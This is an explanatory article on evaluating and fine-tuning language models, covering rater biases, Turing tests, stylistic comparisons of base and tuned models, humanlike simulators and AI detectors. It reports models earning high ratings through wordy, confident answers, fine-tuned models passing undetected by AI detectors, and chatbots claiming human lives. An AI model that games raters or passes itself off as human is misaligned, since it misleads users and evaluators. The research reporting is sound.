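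Raters can also mistake length for quality. When it released ChatGPT, OpenAI partly blamed the model's wordiness on trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. Preference training can strengthen this bias. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes models whose answers become significantly longer after such training but not necessarily better, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes wordy, confident answers as a typical way for a model to earn a high score without being more helpful.

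SFT can also train a model to write longer answers, if trainers write long ones or a developer discards short ones, as the LIMA researchers did. For InstructGPT, a bias toward longer answers may have worked against SFT. Most of the demonstrations were short, so if preference training made the model's answers longer, some of the preference-trained model's advantage over the SFT model could have come from length.

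### What raters judge well

Raters reward more than style. On OpenAI's customer prompts, they recorded whether each answer attempted the right task and obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. Raters need no special knowledge to count paragraphs, and keeping to the limit helps a customer who needs a short product description. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT still had trouble with prompts that set several conditions at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

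Hosking and colleagues also found that overall ratings reflected six of the ten kinds of error they tracked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most, while factual errors lowered it by much less. The raters were clearly reading the answers, because when one answer in a pair belonged to a different prompt, they gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time.

OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's trainers preferred it to GPT-3 because it had been trained on their own work and shared their habits. People who had produced no training data compared the same models and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the trainers did. The trainers' personal taste is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result. This is weaker evidence that the answers were correct, because two groups without specialist knowledge may be impressed by the same confident mistake.

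Neither group had written the requests, so both had to guess what the customer wanted. Someone who asks for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for their career may want practical steps or just encouragement, and a rater can't ask which.

### Designing a better test

Developers comparing a model before and after SFT should also test the base model with a good prompt, to show how much of the gain users could get from prompting alone. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its win rate against InstructGPT from 15% to 29%.

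The test prompts should come from people whose requests aren't in the training data, as they did for InstructGPT. Gudibande and colleagues also removed test prompts whose wording was too close to a training example. The test should include ordinary requests, which reflect what most users will experience, and some requests hard enough that a well-written answer could be wrong.

To control for length, the developer can compare answers of similar length separately. Suppose a tuned model wins 604 of 1,000 comparisons, as follows:

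| Tuned model's answer | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 700 | 462 | 66% |
| About the same length | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| Shorter | 100 | 38 | 38% |

These invented results show an overall win rate of 60%, but little sign of an advantage when the answers are about equally long. The other wins may still reflect better answers, since a longer answer may include a warning or a step that the user needs. Evaluators should read a sample of the longer answers before attributing the whole difference to a bias toward longer answers.

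Fact-checking should be a separate job, preferably done by people who don't also give the overall rating. They can list the claims in each answer, look them up, and report both the number of claims and the share that are correct. Suppose one model makes three claims, all correct, and another makes ten, eight of them correct. The first is more accurate (100% against 80%), but the second gives the user five more correct facts, along with two errors. Thoppilan and colleagues dealt with this by also reporting informativeness, the share of all replies that contained supported information about the world.

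Specialists should judge answers on subjects that ordinary raters can't check. Specialists are expensive, but even a few hundred of their judgments can show how often ordinary raters miss errors. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

The questionnaire can change the ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had to look for particular errors gave overall ratings that tracked those errors more closely. A developer who wants to know what users will like should therefore get first impressions from people who haven't been asked to look for particular errors.

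Averages can also hide consistent differences between raters. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarize news articles, and on average raters judged the best model's summaries about as good as the writers'. But individual raters consistently favored either the model or the writers. A preference score near 50% may therefore mean that half the readers would prefer the other kind of text.

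Language models can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but they can have the same biases as people. GPT-4's ratings of the ChatGPT imitations followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', though GPT-4 preferred the real ChatGPT slightly more often. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with math problems, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that got fewer answers right. Unlike O'Neill and colleagues in 2026, developers should use a judge that didn't influence the training data and compare its judgments with human experts'.

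Small tests can't establish which of two closely matched models is better. With 300 comparisons, each on a different prompt, a measured win rate of 55% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 61%, so the two models may be equally good. With 1,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to about 52% to 58%.

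## Testing whether the text seems human

Helpfulness scores don't measure humanlikeness, because a rater can prefer an answer without mistaking it for a person's work. Researchers measure perceived humanlikeness by asking judges to tell a model's text from a person's. They also measure humanlikeness in the text itself, by counting features such as long nouns or passive verbs and comparing the totals with those for human writing.

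A model can do well when judges compare it with one person at a time, but badly when its messages as a group are compared with people's. Suppose judges take casual typing as a sign of a person, 60% of people type casually, and the model always does. Each judge compares the model with one person, and guesses at random when both type casually. The model wins half of its games against casual typists and all of its games against formal typists, whom the judges mistake for machines, so its win rate is 70%. But its messages as a group are easy to distinguish from people's, because none of them are formal.

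### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in a written conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used his three-party version of the test. In the first two experiments, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a model side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the person. These experiments covered 1,023 games, with 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment platform. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results of a third experiment, which had 205 new participants and allowed 15 minutes.

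| System | Time | Games in which judges picked it as the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
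| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A score of 50% would mean that judges did no better than guessing. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that judges weren't just guessing. If they had been, ELIZA would also have won about half its games.

The persona prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the model was told little more than that it was in a Turing test. GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so the prompt alone raised its win rate from 36% to 73%.

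Judges mostly made small talk about the other party's day, opinions and feelings. When explaining their choices, they cited style more often than knowledge, and they tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informality as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness and the models won by making mistakes the way a person would.

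Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, object to treating a win rate of about 70% as success. If a model's messages were indistinguishable from people's, it would win half the time. A much higher rate means that judges can tell the two apart but mistake which is which, as in the example of casual typing. The test still measures perception, because people talking to a stranger online also go by their impressions.

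The test can't show what SFT contributed, because Jones and Bergen didn't include a base model. SFT could have both helped and hurt. It teaches a model to follow instructions, including instructions to play a character, but it also teaches the assistant-like manner that may have given GPT-4.5 away when it had no persona. To measure these effects, researchers would have to give the same persona to a base model, to that model after SFT, and to the finished chatbot.

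Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried the test in Finnish. They expected judges to do better than in English, because models train on much less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from formal Finnish. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with GPT-5.2. They gave the model the human players' instructions and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They also told it to match the length of the person's answers, which removed one possible clue.

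They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

In the final decisions, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way, for a ratio of 0.03, where zero is chance. Because the sample is small, a true success rate from about 35% to 68% among judges who made a decision would be consistent with this result. Still, the result suggests that a researcher no longer has to design the persona. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but might not be able to work out how to do so.

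Judges also had to explain each choice they made during a game. When they relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. When they relied on memories, feelings or tastes, they did slightly better than chance, with a ratio of 0.14. Segersven and Henttonen use one game to show how colloquial language misled judges. The judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, and picked one answer as human because it had a missing comma and a colloquial form like "gonna". The other answer recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18.

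*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version of the Turing test in which 17 people and 19 models talked together and all acted as judges. Participants still sometimes took models for people, and made some mistakes that the researchers hadn't expected.

### Counting grammatical features

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a set of 67 features for comparing kinds of writing. Software labels the grammar of each sentence and counts how often each feature occurs. The sentence "The application of gentle heat is an effective treatment, softening the wax" has two nominalizations, or nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("application" and "treatment"), and ends with a present participial clause ("softening the wax"). "Warm the wax a little and it'll go soft" has neither feature. One sentence is weak evidence about its author, but the rates over many texts form a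 profile of a writer or a type of writing.

Some features tend to occur together, so Biber grouped them into six dimensions. One runs from involved text, such as a chat between friends, to informational text, such as a research article. A model can write text that is good English but still too informational for a conversation.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used 66 of these features to compare models with people. They took 12,000 human texts, including fiction, news, academic writing and podcast transcripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained.

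Two of the models were base versions of Llama 3, and two were their instruction-tuned versions. The base versions used most features at rates close to people's. Instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people and nominalizations about one and a half to two times as often. The larger models wrote no more like people than the smaller ones did.

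Tuning also changed vocabulary. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models had different oddities. Llama 3 8B overused "Deborah", mainly because one text repeated the name 308 times.

A simple classifier that added up the features could tell the tuned models' text from human text with roughly 93% to 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base models. A more complex classifier, which could use combinations of features, did better on the base models, so their text also differs statistically from human text, though less than the tuned models' text does.

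Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 models in English and Czech using a similar method. People's style also drifts within a text, so the researchers measured each model's departure from the original against the difference between its two halves. For each dimension d, the score is

b_d = (average difference between the human and model continuations) / (standard error of the difference between the two human halves)

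The overall score is the length of the vector of these values, √(Σ b_d²), and a lower score means a closer match. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched best, and differed from the originals about as much as one half of a human text differs from the other. Most models failed on the dimension that concerns how much a text relies on the reader knowing the time and place, but davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, did well on it. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 gave very similar scores to some quite different texts.

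In Czech, even the best model departed from human style about as much as the worst ones did in English. None of the base models worked properly in Czech, so the experiment can't show whether tuning has the same effect there.

Milička and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. This made its style closer to that of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. Part of what people recognize as ChatGPT's style may therefore come from its system prompt rather than its training.

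Continuing a long human text resembles what base models learn to do in pretraining, so these tests may favor them. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) instead used prompts that described the situation, for example by asking for the opening of a story for an online writing forum. Base models tend not to follow such requests, so the study included only instruction-tuned models, seven in all. It covered conversation, research papers, how-to articles, stories and news.

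The researchers measured the distance between sets of texts using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the spread of feature counts as well as their averages, so a model can't do well by producing a typical text every time. In all five kinds of writing, every model's texts were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts normally are from each other. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt did not bring any model into the human range. The models' texts generally varied less than people's, except in conversation, where they varied more.

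### Conversation and variety

Researchers have also tested whether models can write the human side of a conversation. Kang and colleagues gave seven pairs of base and tuned models the start of real conversations and had them write the person's next message. They scored the results with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and gives a value near 1 when they cover the same range. On one set of Reddit conversations and two sets of chatbot conversations, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and their tuned versions scored much lower.

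In one travel-planning conversation, the person had a private list of preferences, and the assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both just said they were fine. The tuned model said it was fine and immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the travel conversations, tuned models fitted three to seven times as many preferences into each message as people or base models did. Such efficiency probably suits an assistant, but people rarely answer "how are you?" by listing what they want. The base models, however, sometimes wandered off the subject.

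Measured humanlikeness can also depend on the counting method. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) studied how much a reply repeats the grammar of the message before it. People do this without noticing. After hearing "I gave you the book", someone is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". Eberstadt broke each sentence into grammar rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and compared eight base models with their tuned versions at 1,901 points in everyday dialogues.

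Tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the grammatical rules in the previous message, and base models reused 14% to 17%. The base models' rates were close to those of the people whose replies they replaced, while every tuned model's rate was higher. But the tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, which creates more chances for overlap. They overlapped more even with unrelated messages. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, tuning reduced the odds of reusing a rule by about 40%. By that measure, the tuned models were closer to people, and the base models reused rules too often.

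Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, measured variety in news writing. They had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* headlines and counted the grammatical constructions and types of word in each collection. One of their measures is the Shannon index:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of each construction. If a writer uses four constructions equally often, H is 1.39. If one of the four accounts for 85% and the others for 5% each, H falls to 0.59. Newer, instruction-tuned models had less varied grammar and vocabulary than base models from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing had barely changed. But the models also differed in age, training data and prompts, so tuning may not have caused the decline.

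The designs of these studies limit which causes they can separate.

| Study | Comparison | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Two Llama 3 models before and after tuning, plus GPT-4o models | All stages of tuning together, for the Llama pairs |
| Milička and colleagues | 16 models, including a Llama 3.1 pair | All stages of tuning for the pair, along with different prompts |
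| Nieth and colleagues | Seven tuned models and human writers | Any part of training, or the prompt |
| Kang and colleagues | Seven matched pairs | All stages of tuning, along with different prompts |
| Eberstadt | Eight matched pairs | All stages of tuning together |
| Gude and colleagues | Older base models and newer tuned ones | Tuning, model age, training data or prompts |

A matched pair shows the effect of tuning as a whole, because both versions start from the same pretrained model. It can't show how much of that effect came from SFT and how much from preference training or RL. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited by Gude and colleagues, tested this more directly by evaluating a model at different stages of training. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made its output significantly less varied than SFT did. They measured repeated word sequences and similarity of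 meaning, so the finding doesn't establish which stage adds nominalizations or participial clauses.

### Where the assistant's style comes from

The most obvious explanation is that trainers followed instructions about tone, though such instructions poorly explain why GPT-4o uses the word "tapestry" in almost a quarter of its texts. A model that imitates answers written to OpenAssistant's guidelines will sound courteous and even-handed. Guidelines like these also encourage formality. According to Reinhart's annotated reading list, *LLM style*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) found that tuned models use more words of Latin and French origin than their base versions, which would favor "assist" over "help".

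Another theory, that the model averages over many writers and so loses their distinctive habits, doesn't fit the way SFT works. The loss is lowest when a model reproduces the mixture of trainers' habits. Always choosing the most probable token could narrow that mixture, but Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference in style between this and ordinary random sampling. Averaging should also put a model near the middle of the human range, but GPT-4o used participial clauses more than five times as often as people did.

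A better version of the theory is that trainers mostly write explanations and advice, which contain more nouns and fewer personal details than conversation does. A model trained on thousands of these examples may carry their style into a story or a chat. Reinhart and colleagues' results fit this theory, since the tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech. A company could test it by adding demonstrations of casual conversation and fiction while keeping the trainers and the other prompts the same.

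Demonstrations written by one model can pass its style to another, as Gudibande and colleagues showed by training models to imitate ChatGPT. Many developers now use such demonstrations, which may be one reason different companies' chatbots sound alike. But synthetic data doesn't always make a model less humanlike. In Nieth and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models were closest to people in conversation, stories and news, although their developers had trained them on synthetic text and the output of larger models. Apertus, trained without such copying from other models, was closest in the other two categories. Synthetic data also can't explain how the first assistant acquired its style.

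Preference training can exaggerate whatever raters like. If raters slightly prefer one of two phrasings, SFT on a mixture of both would preserve the mixture, but RL can make the preferred phrasing appear nearly every time. Kirk and colleagues' finding of reduced variety supports this account, as do earlier studies in which raters favored assertive and longer answers.

Stories provide some evidence that imitation isn't the whole explanation. Reinhart's list describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who generated 20,000 stories with four models. Nearly 90% contained names such as Elias or Elara, settings such as lighthouses, or jobs such as clockmaker. The researchers could search the training data of one model, OLMo, and found that these elements were rare in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that tuning may discourage copyrighted characters and adult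 content, which appear in most stories in the data, and leave the model repeating elements from the small share of stories without them.

A developer's scoring rules may also affect a chatbot's grammar, even if no one wrote in the resulting style. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with a penalty for length, and it became more likely to use some of the denser constructions. This makes sense, because turning clauses into nouns fits the same information into fewer words. The experiment tested only one cause in one model, but it changed the training directly, while most of the other studies compare finished models.

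SFT probably causes much of the assistant's format and formality, since both are visible in the demonstrations. Preference training is a more likely cause of the repetition, and may also make mild habits conspicuous. Researchers could check this by measuring Biber's features in the output of an open model such as Tülu 3 after each training stage, using the same prompts. If participial clauses become common right after SFT, researchers could count them in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain no more of them than other human writing does, the model didn't simply copy the habit from its trainers.

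## Fine-tuning a model to sound more human

Most chatbots write like assistants partly because they are trained on demonstrations of an assistant's answers. A developer can use the same procedure, with the same loss formula, to make a model sound like a novelist, a customer or someone posting on social media by training it on text those people wrote. A real person asked by a friend how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth might type "ugh no idea, my mum would know", which is a poor demonstration for an assistant but a good one for a model of ordinary conversation.

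### BlenderBot

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained Facebook's BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each paired with the discussion before it. They then fine-tuned it on conversations chosen to show personality, knowledge and empathy. In one collection, crowdworkers chatted while playing invented characters, such as someone with green eyes and cat-eye glasses.

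Evaluators compared BlenderBot with Google's chatbot Meena by reading a conversation that each bot had held with a person and choosing the speaker that sounded more human. They chose BlenderBot 65% of the time, and 75% of the time when asked which bot they would rather talk to at length. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) gives the first figure as 67%. Google had not released Meena, so Facebook used about 100 conversations that Google had published. BlenderBot was 3.6 times as large as Meena, so the result doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

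Another of Facebook's tests does isolate the effect of fine-tuning, though it measured engagement, not humanness. Evaluators compared BlenderBot's conversations with conversations between two people. They preferred the fine-tuned model's conversations 49% of the time, and those of a version trained only on the public discussions 36% of the time.

The minimum reply length, a setting outside training, mattered even more. BlenderBot's software searched for the most probable reply, which tends to produce shorter replies than people write, so the researchers required a minimum length. Without it, replies were about half as long and the fine-tuned model's score fell from 49% to 21%.

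BlenderBot showed little knowledge when people questioned it closely, and it overused stock phrases. Facebook AI expected such faults to be more obvious in longer conversations.

### Training on an author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether a model could imitate literary writing well enough to compete with trained writers. They hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

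The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. To turn the books into training examples, they cut each one into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. The description became the prompt, with the author's passage as the answer to imitate. The training data excluded the passages that the test was based on.

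The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers were recruited online. Each reader compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt or, in separate comparisons, the one closer in style to a passage by the author being imitated.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI text in a share p of comparisons, then

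odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p]

The first bracket is the odds of choosing the AI text, and the second is the odds of choosing the human text. A ratio of 1 means an even split. If readers choose the AI text 74% of the time, its odds are about 2.85 and the human text's are about 0.35, so the ratio is about 8. Readers in this example choose the AI text nearly three times as often as the human text, not eight times as often.

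| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (about 27% chose AI) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Experts, style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The percentages for prompted models are conversions from the odds ratios.

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences on both style and quality. They clearly favored the fine-tuned model on style but only modestly on quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%. General readers already liked the prompted models' writing, but they rarely agreed about which excerpt was better.

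The design probably exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning somewhat. The prompted excerpts came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model imitating 30, with a single AI excerpt for each author. The fine-tuned models had also trained on everything the author had published, whereas the study gave the human writers only 20 passages. A 450-word excerpt can show a voice, but not whether a writer can sustain a plot or develop a character over a whole book. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that a person would still have to plan and edit to turn such excerpts into a publishable novel.

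GPT-4o was already a finished chatbot before this training, so the result shows that more SFT can remove much of the assistant's style, including its clichés. Among excerpts produced by prompting without fine-tuning, experts tended to reject those that an AI detector rated as machine-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none.

The method also poses a legal problem because it relies on copying whole books. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that American courts should not treat this copying as fair use when the resulting model imitates the author.

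### What AI detectors recognize

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the main detector in the study of authors, flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned models', and none of the human-written ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted models' excerpts and 0% of the fine-tuned models'.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found a similar drop in detection with social media posts. Ordinary chatbots wrote posts that were too long and had far too many emojis. After fine-tuning on real posts, the models came closer to people in length, emoji use and most grammatical features. Readers could tell AI posts from human ones with 61.2% accuracy before fine-tuning and 53.9% after, where guessing would give 50%. A commercial detector that had been right more than 90% of the time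 on some models' posts did no better than chance after fine-tuning.

Posts from the fine-tuned model still differed from human ones. A detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained on that model's output did better than chance, but its accuracy fell when they trained it on output from a closely related model instead. Someone checking posts online will rarely have samples from the model that wrote them.

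Detectors therefore seem to recognize the writing patterns of familiar chatbots more than machine authorship in general. A high score can be good evidence that a chatbot wrote a text, but a low score is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### Simulating a customer

A short excerpt only has to sound right, but a convincing simulated conversation also has to show the person changing their mind, losing patience and making decisions at believable moments. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the customer in conversations with a business's online assistant. Companies can use simulated customers to test an assistant before real people use it.

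The SFT data came from 8,040 real customer-service conversations. For each customer message, Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a guess at the customer's reasoning and a score for how ready the customer was to go ahead. The fine-tuned model learned to produce the reasoning, the score and the message.

Judges then saw two conversations with the same customer profile, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model had played the customer. Those models wrote too neatly, packed too much information into each message and were too cooperative. Judges were right 61.8% of the time against the simulator trained only with SFT and 49.5% of the time against the full method, about the same as guessing.

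SFT thus accounted for roughly three quarters of the drop. The general-purpose models may have been at a disadvantage, since a well-designed persona prompt greatly improved GPT-4.5's results in the Turing tests. Also, the judges read finished conversations, so they couldn't ask questions.

The SFT-only simulator sounded fairly human but did much worse at matching customers' decisions. In the real conversations, 51% of customers left their contact details, which the researchers counted as a successful sale. The simulated customers did so in 12.2% of conversations with SFT alone and in about 50% with the full method.

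One likely reason is exposure bias, which lets small departures from what a customer would say add up over a conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore added RL, in which the simulator held whole conversations with a fixed assistant. Each conversation received a score:

R = λ₁ × format + λ₂ × outcome + λ₃ × path

The λs are weights. The format score checks that the output has the required parts. The outcome score is 1 if the simulated customer ends exactly as ready to go ahead as the real one did, and 0 otherwise. The path score compares how their readiness changed along the way:

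path = exp[−α(D + β|T* − T|) / T] × η

T is the length of the real conversation and T* the length of the simulated one, both counted in customer messages. D is the total difference between the two series of readiness scores after software aligns them, allowing for one customer moving faster than the other. The factor η lowers the score if the simulated customer's readiness hardly changes, and α and β set how strict the comparison is. Suppose the real customer's scores were 2, 3 and 5, and the simulated customer's were 2, 2, 3 and 5. The software can match both simulated 2s to the single real 2, so D is zero and the only penalty is for the extra message.

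A good conversation can still include a bad message. When a message leaves the simulated customer's readiness further from the real customer's, the training method therefore gives it less credit, or discourages it more strongly if the conversation scores badly.

Practice on whole conversations explains only part of the improvement. The SFT-only simulator matched the real customer's final decision in 57.6% of cases. A version without the multi-turn part of RL matched it in 74.3%, and the full method in 79.0%.

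SFT alone may be enough for some simulations. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on transcripts from public videos of real encounters between police and civilians, so that officers could practice calming people down. When an officer ordered a driver out of the car, one model's reply started with "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request" before fine-tuning and "I ain't getting out!" afterward.

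Two specialists, a police instructor and an expert in crisis intervention, rated the results on 12 scenarios. The best fine-tuned model averaged 4.28 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2.31 for the untuned models. The gap between tuned and untuned models is large, but two raters and 12 scenarios are too few to show that the fine-tuned model is better than Gemini. The researchers didn't test whether practicing with the model makes officers better at their jobs.

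### Rewarding humanlike traits

Preference training can make a model sound more human without giving it any human text to copy. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, started with 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. GPT-5 compared the human and the AI in each game and listed what seemed to give them away. The researchers condensed these reasons into 16 traits and combined them in a formula:

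humanlikeness = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂ + … + A₁₆W₁₆ + b

Each A is a rating from 1 to 5 for how strongly a conversation shows a trait, each W is the weight of that trait, and b is a constant. The researchers fitted the weights to separate people from models as well as possible. Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight, at 1.37, followed by small typing errors and informal grammar at 0.71. Natural, idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73, even though GPT-5 had identified it as a human trait. The formula therefore describes what separated people from models in those games, where some models' replies were strongly geared towards sounding casual, rather than what makes writing human in general.

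Several models then wrote conversations in which they played patients. GPT-5 rated the conversations on the 16 traits, and the researchers trained other models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. They left out SFT to isolate the effect of the score.

To test HAL, 69 people played doctors and talked to two simulated patients at a time. One Qwen model with HAL won 61.8% of its comparisons for humanlikeness, compared with 53.6% for the same model without HAL and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Ties and uncertain choices earned partial credit. Each model had only a little over 200 comparisons, so chance could explain much of the eight-point difference between the two Qwen versions.

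HAL makes it easy to see which habits the training rewards, but a model can overdo them. After training, the Qwen model's ratings on several traits, including brevity, varied less between conversations. This consistency may help the model win comparisons while making its conversations as a group less like people's. SFT on real conversations has an advantage here because it also trains the model on people who ramble or write formally.

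### Do users want it?

People who read fiction or practice a difficult conversation have an obvious reason to want humanlike text. Someone asking a chatbot for information may not. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, studied this with a measure called HumT, which uses the older language model GPT-2 to compare two probabilities:

HumT = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text)]

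The HumT score is positive for text to which GPT-2 assigns a higher probability after "he said" or "she said". "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below. HumT measures personal tone, not whether readers would think a person wrote the text. "Happy to help!" has a personal tone, but a judge in a Turing test might well take it as a sign of a chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five large collections of paired answers. People chose the preferred answers in four of them, and an AI model chose in the fifth. In all five, the preferred answers had a less humanlike tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, which has many questions about values and politics, but was only about 4% there. For greetings, the preferred answers were about 3% more humanlike, though that difference could be due to chance. Answers about life advice and creative writing had a more humanlike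 tone overall, but people still tended to prefer the less humanlike answer in each pair. The researchers found no significant differences by age, gender, race or experience with chatbots.

These comparisons don't show that tone caused the preference, because people may have been choosing the more useful answer. In one pair, the rejected answer to a programming question was a cheerful promise to help, and the preferred one explained what to do.

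Cheng and colleagues used preference training to make a Llama model sound less human, then had raters compare its answers with the original's. Raters preferred the new version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%. That difference could be due to chance, so the less personal tone had no clear effect on how much raters liked the answers. Those who liked the original called it friendly and engaging. Others found it wordy or objected to a machine saying sorry when it can't feel anything.

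An assistant can also sound more natural without being more effusive. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), the freelancing company Upwork hired professional scriptwriters to write casual conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. In one, a car buyer is interested in trucks. The scriptwriter's assistant mentions a popular truck and asks whether the buyer has driven one, while a language model's reply lists six questions on topics such as towing, fuel and budget.

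After fine-tuning on these scripts, a Llama model wrote replies that were about 40% closer to the writers' in content and style than older, untuned models' replies were, and about as close as GPT-5's. Raters scored similarity to the script, so this doesn't show that users would like the replies more. It does suggest that trainers can write demonstrations that are both useful and conversational if their instructions ask for that.

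### Warmth, deception and misplaced trust

The case for warmth is strongest when people need the conversation itself. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people preferred more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. A medical student practicing how to deliver bad news will also learn little from a simulated patient who replies in tidy paragraphs instead of interrupting and getting upset.

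A humanlike tone risks suggesting understanding or concern that isn't there. Cheng and colleagues found that HumT scores rose with measures of warmth and, much more strongly, of social closeness. They cite other studies that link such language to excessive trust, emotional dependence and giving away private information. They didn't measure these harms themselves, so their results don't show how often a humanlike tone hurts anyone.

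Developers can reduce this risk by separating a chatbot's conversational style from its claims about itself. A chatbot can use contractions, short replies and a relaxed tone without claiming anything false. But the crowdworkers who wrote BlenderBot's training conversations also mentioned having jobs, children and glasses, and a model that imitates them learns to claim such things too. In one of the pairs that Cheng and colleagues list, a user asked a chatbot's age and rejected the answer 30 in favor of one saying it was an AI without a physical form. Developers can keep the crowdworkers' natural phrasing and remove the invented lives, unless users know they are talking to a simulated character.

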